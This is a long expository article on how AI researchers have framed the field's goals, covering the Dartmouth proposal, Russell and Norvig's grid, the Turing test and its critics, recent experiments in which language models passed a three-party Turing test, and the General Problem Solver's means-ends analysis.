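# The stated goals of artificial intelligence: the Turing test, the General Problem Solver, Marr's information-processing problems, AGI, and the division between science and engineering

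## What artificial intelligence set out to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field in which researchers build machines, now almost always computer programs, to do things that take intelligence when people do them. Researchers have never agreed on the field's ultimate goal. Some want to explain how minds work. Others want to build useful machines, or one machine that can do whatever a person can. Many work on a single problem, such as speech recognition, without caring much about the goal of the field as a whole.

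*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) distinguishes two current meanings of "AI". The term can mean a research programme, the attempt to create computer-based agents that behave in complex ways and reach goals. It can also mean the methods that researchers in that programme use, many of which now have users elsewhere. A bank can use one of these methods to catch card fraud without having a view on the nature of intelligence. The question of what AI is for concerns the research programme, which has an unusually clear founding document.

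### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (31 August 1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could work together for two months the next summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth. Minsky, at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Shannon, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had developed the statistical theory of information.

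They based the project on a conjecture: that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" has, in principle, a description so precise that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that could handle language, arrive at abstract ideas, improve themselves, and deal with problems that only people could solve at the time. One summer, they thought, might bring a significant advance on at least one of these. McCarthy and colleagues then listed seven aspects of the problem:

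1. Automatic computers. Existing machines might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.
2. Language. Much of human thought might consist of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture.
3. Neuron nets. How could a set of hypothetical neurons be arranged so as to form concepts?
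4. The size of a calculation. If a machine can check any proposed answer to a problem, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in turn. That is hopelessly inefficient, and to say exactly why, one needs a theory of how complex a calculation is.
5. Self-improvement.
6. Abstractions, and how a machine might form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity. Perhaps creative thinking is competent thinking plus a little randomness, under the guidance of intuition.

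The list includes both neuron nets, which are models of something in the head, and the size of a calculation, which is a mathematical topic that would be just as interesting if brains did not exist. The conjecture is mixed in the same way. It can be read as a claim that intelligence consists of processes that have exact descriptions, which can be tested by building working simulations. It can also be read as a plan for building machines, in which the description is only a specification and what matters is that the machine works. A machine that solved every problem people can solve, but by methods no person uses, would be a complete success for a builder and still settle very little about how people think.

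The proposers did not choose between the readings. Shannon offered to study a series of "brain models", each matched to an environment, starting with simple theoretical environments and working towards harder ones. Rochester, who wanted a machine that showed originality, saw two reasonable approaches. One was to find out how the brain produces originality and copy that. The other was to take a class of real problems that need originality and try to write a program to solve them. He thought either would probably succeed eventually, but could not say which would be quicker or how many years or generations it would take. He had put most of his effort into the first approach. Simulating neuron nets had taught him something about nets and neurons but had given him no way to solve such problems, so he planned to try writing the program next.

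A mailing list sent out after the summer, with McCarthy as its contact, leaned towards engineering. It defined the AI problem as making a machine behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving", which concerns only behaviour. Erler and Müller instead connect the original programme closely with cognitive science, the study of natural intelligence. In their account, researchers would develop computational models of natural intelligence and then run them on different hardware. Both accounts have support in the 1955 text.

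The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes whether machines can think at all from whether they can approach or surpass the human level, and treats the Dartmouth proposers as aiming for the human level. That seems right, since they asked for a summer's funding to make machines solve problems "now reserved for humans".

### Some terms

An algorithm is a set of exact instructions that a computer can follow to turn an input into an output. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as a rough estimate of how far a chess position is from a win, that usually helps a program find a good answer but does not guarantee one. In symbolic AI, people write facts and rules in an explicit notation, often mathematical logic, and the program reasons by manipulating those symbols. In machine learning, a program improves by adjusting itself to data or experience, so programmers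 do not have to write a rule for every case. A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and produce computer code.

### Goals, criteria and benchmarks

Ultimate goals, criteria of success, and benchmarks are different things, though people often confuse them. An *ultimate goal* is the final purpose a research community states for its work. A *criterion of success* is an observable condition that people take to show that they have reached a goal. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

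In chess, a programmer's ultimate goal might be to understand how a thinker picks one good move out of a vast number of possible ones. The criterion of success could be beating the world champion. A benchmark might be a file of a few hundred positions, each with a known best move, and a point for every one the program finds. IBM's computer Deep Blue met the criterion when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but McCarthy thought nobody had reached the goal. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding. He recalled a remark by the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod that chess is the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly in which geneticists study inheritance. McCarthy complained that competition and commerce had taken over, as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit fly races and put their effort into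 breeding winners.

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge holds a text conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. McCarthy accepted that a machine that passes is certainly intelligent, but he pointed out that an intelligent machine might fail because it does not know enough about humans to imitate one. A field that adopted the game as its ultimate goal would have to work on imitating humans as well as on intelligence.

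Some researchers have tried to do without the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* attributes to Allen Newell, who attended the Dartmouth summer, a 1973 definition of AI as building artifacts that count as intelligent if they do well on mental tests made for people, from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale to tests of creativity or mechanical ability. Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY (1968), which solved geometric puzzles of the kind "this figure is to that one as this third figure is to which?", belongs to this tradition. The approach is attractive because psychologists have already written the tests and the scoring rules. McCarthy's article gives a good reason for caution. Children who can repeat back a long string of digits tend to have other intellectual abilities too, so the task is useful in an IQ test, but even a very limited computer can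 do it perfectly. A test item can be informative about people because certain abilities tend to occur together in people, and we can't assume the same of a machine.

### What researchers use a goal for

Rochester and his colleagues used neuron nets to test a theory of how the brain forms concepts, and their first set of experiments led them to revise some of the theory's details. This was progress toward understanding the brain, but not yet toward a machine that solves problems with originality. The choice of what to work on next also depended on which of these was the goal.

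Researchers also need a goal to know when they have finished, and its wording can matter a lot. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed name for AI of broad, roughly human or greater ability. OpenAI has publicly defined it by the ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Yet *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI will have achieved AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check this criterion, but it is only loosely tied to the goal of general ability, because a company could conceivably earn the money with a system that does a few things extremely well, or build a very general system and lose money on it.

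Researchers also state goals to get funding, since funders want to know what the work is for. In the Dartmouth typescript, the conjecture comes two pages before the total of estimated expenses. The danger is that incentives such as funding start to determine the goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks adequate scientific, engineering or social merit. Their examples include the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring researchers reputation and funding even where the scores are a poor guide to how a system performs in use. This resembles McCarthy's fruit fly race, with more money involved. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word hides differences in what people want.

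### Russell and Norvig's grid

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their widely used textbook, sorted the possible goals of AI by whether the aim is to match human performance or an ideal standard of rationality, and by whether it concerns how the system thinks or only how it acts. These distinctions give four cells, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as possible goals for the field. The example systems here are one way of filling in the cells.

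| | Like humans | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | General Problem Solver | Logic Theorist |
| **Acting** | ANALOGY | Deep Blue |

The General Problem Solver, which Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957, belongs under thinking like humans because Newell and Simon wanted it to reach right answers the way people do, and compared its reasoning steps with those of people working on the same problems. Logic Theorist, an earlier program that Newell and Simon showed at Dartmouth, proved elementary theorems in propositional logic. It belongs under thinking rationally, whatever its makers hoped to learn about people, because a proof must be valid and validity does not depend on how people think. ANALOGY belongs under acting like humans because it was judged only by its answers on a human test, though a program that plays the imitation game would be a clearer example. Deep Blue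 acted rationally within chess, and nobody needed it to play or think like a person.

"Rationally" has an exact meaning here, which the encyclopedia takes from a 1997 paper by Russell. Treat an agent as a function $f$ from what it has perceived to what it does. Place it in environments from some class $\mathbf{E}$, and let a performance measure $U$ score the sequence of states that follows. If $V(f, \mathbf{E}, U)$ is the expected score, the perfectly rational agent is

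$$f_{opt} = \arg\max_f V(f, \mathbf{E}, U),$$

that is, whichever function has the highest expected score. For chess, $\mathbf{E}$ is the game and $U$ rewards winning. An algorithm for perfect chess is easy to specify and far too slow to run, so Russell proposed a more modest target, bounded optimality. Fix a machine $M$, consider only the set $\mathcal{P}(M)$ of programs that can run on it, and look for the best of those:

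$$P_{opt,M} = \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(M)} V(\mathit{Agent}(P, M), \mathbf{E}, U).$$

Neither formula mentions human beings, which is a large part of the appeal for Russell and Norvig, who favour the "acting rationally" cell. The formulas don't specify where $\mathbf{E}$ and $U$ come from. A chess programmer can write them down in an afternoon, but nobody has a nearly complete model of the environment for a machine that has to cope with the whole physical and social world.

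Each cell is a type of goal, and a researcher can work towards more than one. People who study automated planning, for instance, often work on reasoning in isolation but hope that someone will use the results in systems that act. Rochester was working towards two of these goals before the field had a name.

### McCarthy's answer

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, McCarthy asks whether AI aims at human-level intelligence and answers "Yes." He explains that the field is ultimately trying to write a program that matches humans at solving problems and achieving goals, but adds that many people in particular research areas are much less ambitious. McCarthy deposited an early version of the text in an online archive in February 1998 and was still revising it in November 2007.

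McCarthy defined AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines" and intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. He considered using computers to understand human intelligence a related task, but he left AI researchers free to use methods that nobody had observed in people. He admitted that there was as yet no solid definition of intelligence that didn't refer to humans, because nobody could say in general which kinds of computation count as intelligent. His account spans two cells of the grid because it combines a rational agent's task with a human standard of performance.

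McCarthy's ambition was also narrower than that of some of his colleagues. Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott's 1985 textbook, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave the ultimate goal as building a person "or, more humbly, an animal". McCarthy noted that the human mind has many peculiarities and doubted that anyone was serious about imitating all of them. He still saw the division in method that Rochester had described in 1955, between researchers who imitated human psychology or physiology and those who studied common-sense facts about the world and the problems it poses. He expected both approaches to succeed eventually, though progress on both seemed slow to him.

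In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy argued that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many people to redefine AI. Some of the new definitions ruled out human-level AI, because they left to humans parts of a task that a human-level program should do itself. He thought this held the field back, especially when students took these definitions seriously. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think a badly chosen goal does real damage, but they want many specific goals in place of a single grand one, which is nearly the opposite of what McCarthy wanted.

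The main attempts to say what AI is for, by date:

- 1950: Turing proposes the imitation game as a replacement for the question whether machines can think.
- 1957: Newell, Shaw and Simon begin the General Problem Solver, which keeps its solving method apart from its knowledge of the task.
- 1970s onwards: researchers propose to separate a scientific goal, explaining intelligence, from an engineering goal, building systems that do useful work.
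- 1977: David Marr, who studied vision, argues that AI should look for information-processing problems with clean solutions.
- 2000s onwards: a growing number of researchers, and later companies, adopt artificial general intelligence as the name of the goal.

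## The Turing test as a goal

Five years before the Dartmouth proposal, Turing (1950) took up the question "Can machines think?" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing was a British mathematician who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computing machines in the 1930s. He thought that trying to settle the question from the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would amount to running an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game.

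### The rules of the game

Three people play the imitation game: a man (A), a woman (B), and an interrogator of either sex (C). C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man. C asks them questions, and they type their answers so that their voices give nothing away. A tries to make C get it wrong. B tries to help C, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because A can say the same. A machine then takes A's place. Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether C will now be wrong as often as when a man and a woman play.

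Turing left it unclear whom the machine should imitate. If the machine simply replaces player A, it has to pass as a woman while competing against a woman. Later in the paper a man takes B's part, which suggests that the machine only has to pass as a human. The AI researchers Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), called these versions the gender test and the species test. They found the gender test rather clever, because a judge busy comparing men with women would not think of looking for a machine. Most later experimenters have used the species test.

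C can raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample questions, C asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), sets a small chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he expects a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would reveal that it is a machine.

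### The forecast and the child machine

Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers, with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits, to play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The machine would then fool at least three judges in ten. This was a forecast of how far machines would get by about 2000, but people have often mistaken it for a pass mark. Hayes and Ford also misreport the figures as ten minutes and a 70 per cent success rate for the machine. Turing's opening question uses a different standard, which is that the interrogator should be wrong as often as with two human players. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

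How would anyone write such a program? Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people could do the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away:

$$60 \times 1{,}000 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9.$$

Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so that a programmer could imitate it fairly easily. An experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it.

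Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. Since a single reward or punishment carries very little information, the teacher would also need a language for giving orders. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine. Today's large language models, which learn from text, are much closer to this proposal than to the work of sixty careful programmers.

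### A goal, a criterion or a thought experiment?

Turing's paper contains evidence for all three. He calls the game "the proposed criterion" and later "our criterion for 'thinking'". *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, by the philosopher Blay Whitby, argues that commentators turned the game into an operational test, meaning a measurement that defines what it measures, and that Turing himself was always careful to write "the game". The second claim is wrong, because Turing also writes "our test" several times and considers tightening it in case telepathy is real. Whitby has a stronger case when he denies that Turing offered a definition. Turing concedes that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet fail because it thinks very differently from a person. He calls this objection very strong, and answers only that nobody need worry about it if a machine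 does play well. Passing is therefore sufficient for his purpose, but he leaves open whether it is necessary.

The thought-experiment reading rests mainly on Turing's reply to the suggestion that the game be tried at once with existing computers. He says the question is whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well". He also leaves out much that an experimenter would need to know, such as who the judges should be. Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar whose talk at a Royal Society anniversary event was reported in *Communications of the ACM*, counts seven different imitation games in the paper. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), remembered him reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. This does not make the paper a joke, but it does suggest that Turing was not writing a formal testing standard.

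But he called this reply "only the short answer", and he returns to the matter in the last section. He writes there that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He then discusses what people should do in the meantime to make the experiment succeed, and describes the problem as finding out how to program machines to play the game. This passage is the best evidence that he meant the game as a goal.

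Most of Turing's paper fits the reading that the test is a criterion rather than a goal. Turing comes closest to stating an ultimate goal a few lines from the end, where he hopes that machines will eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". The child machine is a method for reaching that goal, and the game is a test of whether a machine has reached it.

### How others made it a goal

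Matt Ginsberg's 1993 textbook *Essentials of Artificial Intelligence*, which Hayes and Ford quote, defined AI as the attempt to build a physical symbol system that reliably passes the Turing test. "Physical symbol system" is Newell and Simon's term for a machine that works by manipulating symbols. This definition turns the test from a criterion of success into the field's ultimate goal, so researchers who work on anything else have to show how their work contributes to it.

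The Loebner Prize was an annual contest based on the Turing test, held from 1991 to 2019. Judges talked to programs and people by text and tried to tell which were which. The best program each year won a small prize. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the organisers never awarded the grand prize, which they reserved for a program that passed robustly.

The Harvard computer scientist Shieber (1993) reported on the first contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. He concluded that it had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that the technology of the time was not ready for it. Hayes and Ford give examples of what the contest rewarded. One winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at the speed of a human typist. Judges instantly recognized many programs as machines because they resembled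 ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA picks out key words such as "father" and fits them into stock replies. Some judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

### The argument for the test

Contestants may have used tricks, but that does not show that the test is a bad one. The case for treating a pass as proof of intelligence has three premises:

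1. A judge can use conversation to probe any intellectual ability.
2. If a judge who is free to do this cannot tell the machine from a person, the machine performs as well as a person does.
3. Whatever performs as well as a person, across all those abilities, is intelligent.

Turing claimed slightly less than the first of these, since he thought that questions and answers could bring in "almost any" field of human endeavour. He deliberately excluded physical skills, so that nobody would penalise a machine for its looks or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Hayes and Ford complain that this leaves out much of what AI researchers study, including vision and robotics. Their complaint is reasonable against a goal for the whole field, but weaker against a test of purely intellectual ability.

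The inference that the machine performs as well as the person because the judge can't tell them apart is weaker. Hayes and Ford point out that psychology students learn never to design an experiment to detect nothing. If the judge finds no difference, there may be none, or the judge may have asked the wrong questions. Choosing the right questions requires some idea of what intelligence is, which the game was supposed to make unnecessary. Adding a weak machine as a control partly solves this problem. If the judges catch the weak machine and miss the strong one, they are at least paying attention, but a better judge might still have caught the strong one.

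### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Block argued against inferring intelligence from performance. He first strengthened the position he wanted to refute. He removed the human judges, because they can be gullible or prejudiced against machines, and required only a capacity to respond, because intelligent beings may be paralysed or unwilling to answer. Under the resulting definition, intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to keep giving sensible replies to any series of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

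Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a stored list. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many strings of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. A very large, well-funded team goes through these strings and keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. The team might give that party a definite character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and it continues this way for the hour. Every reply is sensible, but somebody thought of each one before the conversation started, and Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

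Block denies that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by considering what happens inside the machine. He describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board, so that they are in effect playing each other. When we learn this, we stop thinking him a genius, because a performance that only echoes someone else's intelligence is poor evidence of one's own. We do not feel that we have redefined the word.

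The machine is also absurdly large. Block cites an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, assumes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for the hour. The number of strings is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a claim about the concept of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, so a machine that is merely logically possible refutes it. Making the test longer does not help, since the team can make a longer list, and no human being could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

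*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) defends the test by concluding that no memorising machine could pass it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (Ben-Yami) argues instead that if the machine is unintelligent, the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, so Block has not shown that internal processes matter.

Block's argument seems to succeed against the Turing test as a definition of intelligence but to have little force against it as evidence of intelligence. Nobody can build a machine with $10^{1500}$ entries, so a machine that passes a demanding test must be doing something else, which may well be intelligent. Block's more practical worry is about undemanding tests. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people could perhaps pass with a small stock of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's.

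### French's subcognitive questions

French (1990) argued that an intelligent machine could fail the test. People have a vast network of associations, most of which they never notice, and French called questions that draw on it subcognitive. For example, a judge might ask how well an invented word would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. The question has no factual answer, but people who have grown up with cereals, advertisements and similar-sounding words tend to agree on one. French argued that judges could always use such questions to identify a computer that had not experienced the world as humans do.

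*Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) added that such questions can detect even physical differences between the candidates, because people's bodies affect the associations they make, and these associations show in typed answers. If French is right, this undermines Turing's assumption that the game draws "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities.

French's argument is a serious objection to the test as a goal, because anyone building a machine to pass it would have to reproduce the effects of a human childhood and a human body, whether or not those effects are relevant to intelligence. The argument does not refute the claim that passing is sufficient for intelligence, and if anything it makes a pass more impressive. French also doubted that anyone could repair the test so that it measured intelligence in general, because the physical, subcognitive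 and cognitive levels are too entangled in human beings. He preferred to study abilities such as categorising, generalising, making analogies and learning.

In 2001 Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could give human-like answers to subcognitive questions by picking up the associations from text. The program counted how often words occurred together on 350 million web pages. French replied, in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, that the program failed even on simple questions because it could not take account of context or of how the words in a question were related. Language models also learn from text, but they do take account of context, so this particular reply does not apply to them.

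A broader version of the worry concerns culture. What a remark means depends on what the speakers already take for granted, which depends on earlier conversations, and so on with no obvious end. On this view, Turing was wrong to assume that rules and instruction could give a machine what it needs for human conversation, and training a bigger model on more text would not provide it either.

### Did the test harm the field?

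Hayes and Ford accepted that the test had helped get AI started, but they thought that by 1995 it was doing damage and belonged in the history books. They objected, among other things, that a player in the species test has to do more than converse. It must persuade the judge that its human opponent is the machine, so it has to keep track of the impression it is making, hide any inhuman talent and lie about itself. They concluded that a field with this goal would be building "an artificial con artist". David Marr had also complained about mimicry in the 1970s.

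They also thought the test led AI researchers to disown their own successes. Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem, were useful products, but people called them "brittle" because they worked only on the problems they were designed for. Other single-purpose machines, such as lawnmowers, don't get this criticism. Engineers were putting AI techniques into cameras, photocopiers and cars without calling them AI. Vision researchers had a well-defined subject but had to seem to abandon AI to pursue it, since a machine with only some of a mind's abilities can't pass the test. Outsiders who took the test as the field's aim thought the field was failing. In 1994, a writer in *The Atlantic* called traditional AI "a backwater at best".

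The comparison with flight is the best-known part of the article. For centuries, people who wanted to fly tried to copy birds. This was sensible while nobody knew which features mattered, since the feathers or even the beak might have been essential. The equivalent of the Turing test would have been to build a machine that nobody could tell from a bird by watching it fly. The Wright brothers and others made progress when they dropped that aim and worked separately on lift, power-to-weight ratio, lateral stability and control. Aircraft still cannot land on a branch, but nobody considers this a failure of aeronautics. Once flying machines existed, scientists used them for controlled experiments and learned what an aerofoil does, which allowed them to recognise one in a gull's wing. According to Hayes and Ford, giving up imitation helped the engineering and eventually helped people understand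 birds.

The comparison is persuasive about method, but the only evidence of harm is a textbook definition, a magazine article and Hayes and Ford's impressions of how people talked. They also say that a researcher who announced the test as an immediate goal would probably not be taken seriously, so the test can't have guided much daily work. They are more convincing about harm to the field's reputation. They even suggest that John Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI, between having a mind and simulating one, may come partly from an insight into the test, which does ask a machine to simulate.

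Defenders have replied that critics attack something Turing never proposed. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Weizenbaum co-opted the original test and that six of the most common criticisms are unfair to Turing's argument and to the history of AI. Turing suggested using several interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right, which gives a graded score and answers the charge that the test is all or nothing.

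### Jones and Bergen's experiments

For most of this debate, no machine came close to passing. In older three-party tests, judges picked out language models more than 90 per cent of the time. This changed with the experiments that Jones and Bergen (2026) reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They circulated a first version in 2025 and published the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 19 May 2026.

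Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then at the University of California San Diego, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

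The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA as a control. Jones and Bergen prompted all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some useful background information. In the "persona" condition, they also instructed GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

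The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Guessing would produce a rate of 50 per cent.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
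| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5 clearly passed, since interrogators in both groups chose it over the real person in most games. LLaMa's result with the undergraduates is less clear. Its 45 per cent counted as a pass because it was not significantly below 50, but there were only 108 games, and by a simple calculation the uncertainty is about nine points either way. Even without the persona, both models met the standard of Turing's forecast overall, which was to fool three judges in ten. ELIZA came within three points of that standard among the Prolific participants, which is a good reason not to use the forecast as a pass mark.

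Including ELIZA helps with Hayes and Ford's worry about detecting no difference, since judges who reliably identified it as a machine were not just guessing. Judges can also have odd reasons for their choices. Many of those who judged ELIZA to be human did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to behave, including one who didn't think an AI would be so rude.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) raises a different objection to this line of research. By the logic of the test, a machine should never outperform people, so its best possible score is 50 per cent. On this view, a rate of 73 per cent means that the judges could tell the witnesses apart but labelled them the wrong way round. Jones and Bergen answer that some people would also beat others in the test, and that a machine may fit a judge's idea of a human better than most humans do. This seems a fair answer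 if the question is whether machines can pass for people, but in giving it they concede that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's expectations.

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, a response to the first version, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that fooling many people some of the time does not mean a machine could fool a trained judge. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts or pay judges for accuracy, and they list both as future work. Their 15-minute games address only the complaint that five minutes is too short.

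French's prediction also remains partly open, because he had a rigorous interrogator in mind. Still, questions about human experience were among the least effective these judges asked, probably because the models had learned from so much writing about it. The undergraduates could use their shared culture to ask about campus slang and lunch spots. They did better than the Prolific participants, but they still chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student 69 per cent of the time.

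### Why the work went on

Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like those in Turing's examples. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Conversation may be able to probe any intellectual ability, but that does not help much if judges don't use it that way. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since everyone knows that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

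The effect of the persona fits Hayes and Ford's account well. They predicted that a machine assembled from useful techniques would be superhuman in some ways and inept in others, and that its makers would have to disguise it. GPT-4.5 did need a disguise, and Jones and Bergen had to supply the persona because instructing the model to convince the interrogator was not enough. But Hayes and Ford were too pessimistic in thinking that human conversation might always be beyond computers. A system that learned mainly by predicting text has managed at least fifteen minutes of it.

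Philosophers still disagree about what a pass proves. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think language models have passed and infer that they show signs of thinking, people who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed. The answer matters less to researchers who build AI systems. The result, like Deep Blue's win at chess, met a criterion without achieving the larger goals. Researchers who want to explain the mind still have to find out how these models produce their answers, and a useful assistant does not need to pretend to be human.

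*Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence, describes an article published in *Science* that August. The article says the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but argues that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people talk about AGI and superintelligence, and presumably how they design newer tests of general intelligence. It calls on evaluators to stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human being.

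## The General Problem Solver and the goal of generality

Turing's criterion depends only on what a judge can read in a conversation. Newell, Shaw and Simon were more interested in the steps between a problem and its answer. They wanted the General Problem Solver (GPS) to be both a single program that could solve many kinds of problem and a theory of how people solve them. Anyone who doubted the theory could run the program and compare its output with what a person did on the same problem.

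*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early outline of the General Problem Solver (GPS). *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) described one version in full technical detail. Newell explained that the name expressed a hope that GPS would handle a wide range of tasks, and that it also reflected the program's design, since much of its organisation did not depend on the task. The evidence fell well short of that hope, because GPS-2-2 had complete information for only two kinds of task, symbolic logic and the river-crossing puzzle Missionaries and Cannibals.

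### Means-ends analysis

GPS treats a problem as getting from one *object* to another. An object might be a logical formula, or a description of who is on which bank of a river. An *operator*, such as a rule of logic or a boat trip, turns one object into another. A *difference* is a way in which two objects don't match, and a *table of connections* lists the operators relevant to each difference. GPS's method, means-ends analysis, is to find a difference between the current object and the goal, then apply an operator that reduces it.

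Newell and Simon used the example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start. It needs a new battery, and repair shops have batteries, so the parent now has the smaller problem of getting a repair shop to bring one. Once the parent has solved that problem, they return to the original goal.

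GPS does this with three types of goal, each of which can create others:

1. *Transform* object A into object B. GPS matches the two. If they are identical, it has finished. Otherwise it sets up a goal to reduce the difference it has found, which yields a new object A′, and then a goal to transform A′ into B.
2. *Reduce* a difference between A and B. GPS looks up the difference in the table, takes the first untried operator that passes a quick test of feasibility, and sets up a goal to apply it.
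3. *Apply* an operator to A. GPS compares A with the form of input that the operator requires. If A fits, GPS produces the new object. If not, it sets up a goal to reduce the difference between A and the required form.

Creating subgoals could easily go on forever, so GPS limits the depth of goals, checks whether a new goal duplicates an old one, and ranks differences by difficulty. It can reject a subgoal that looks no easier than the goal it serves.

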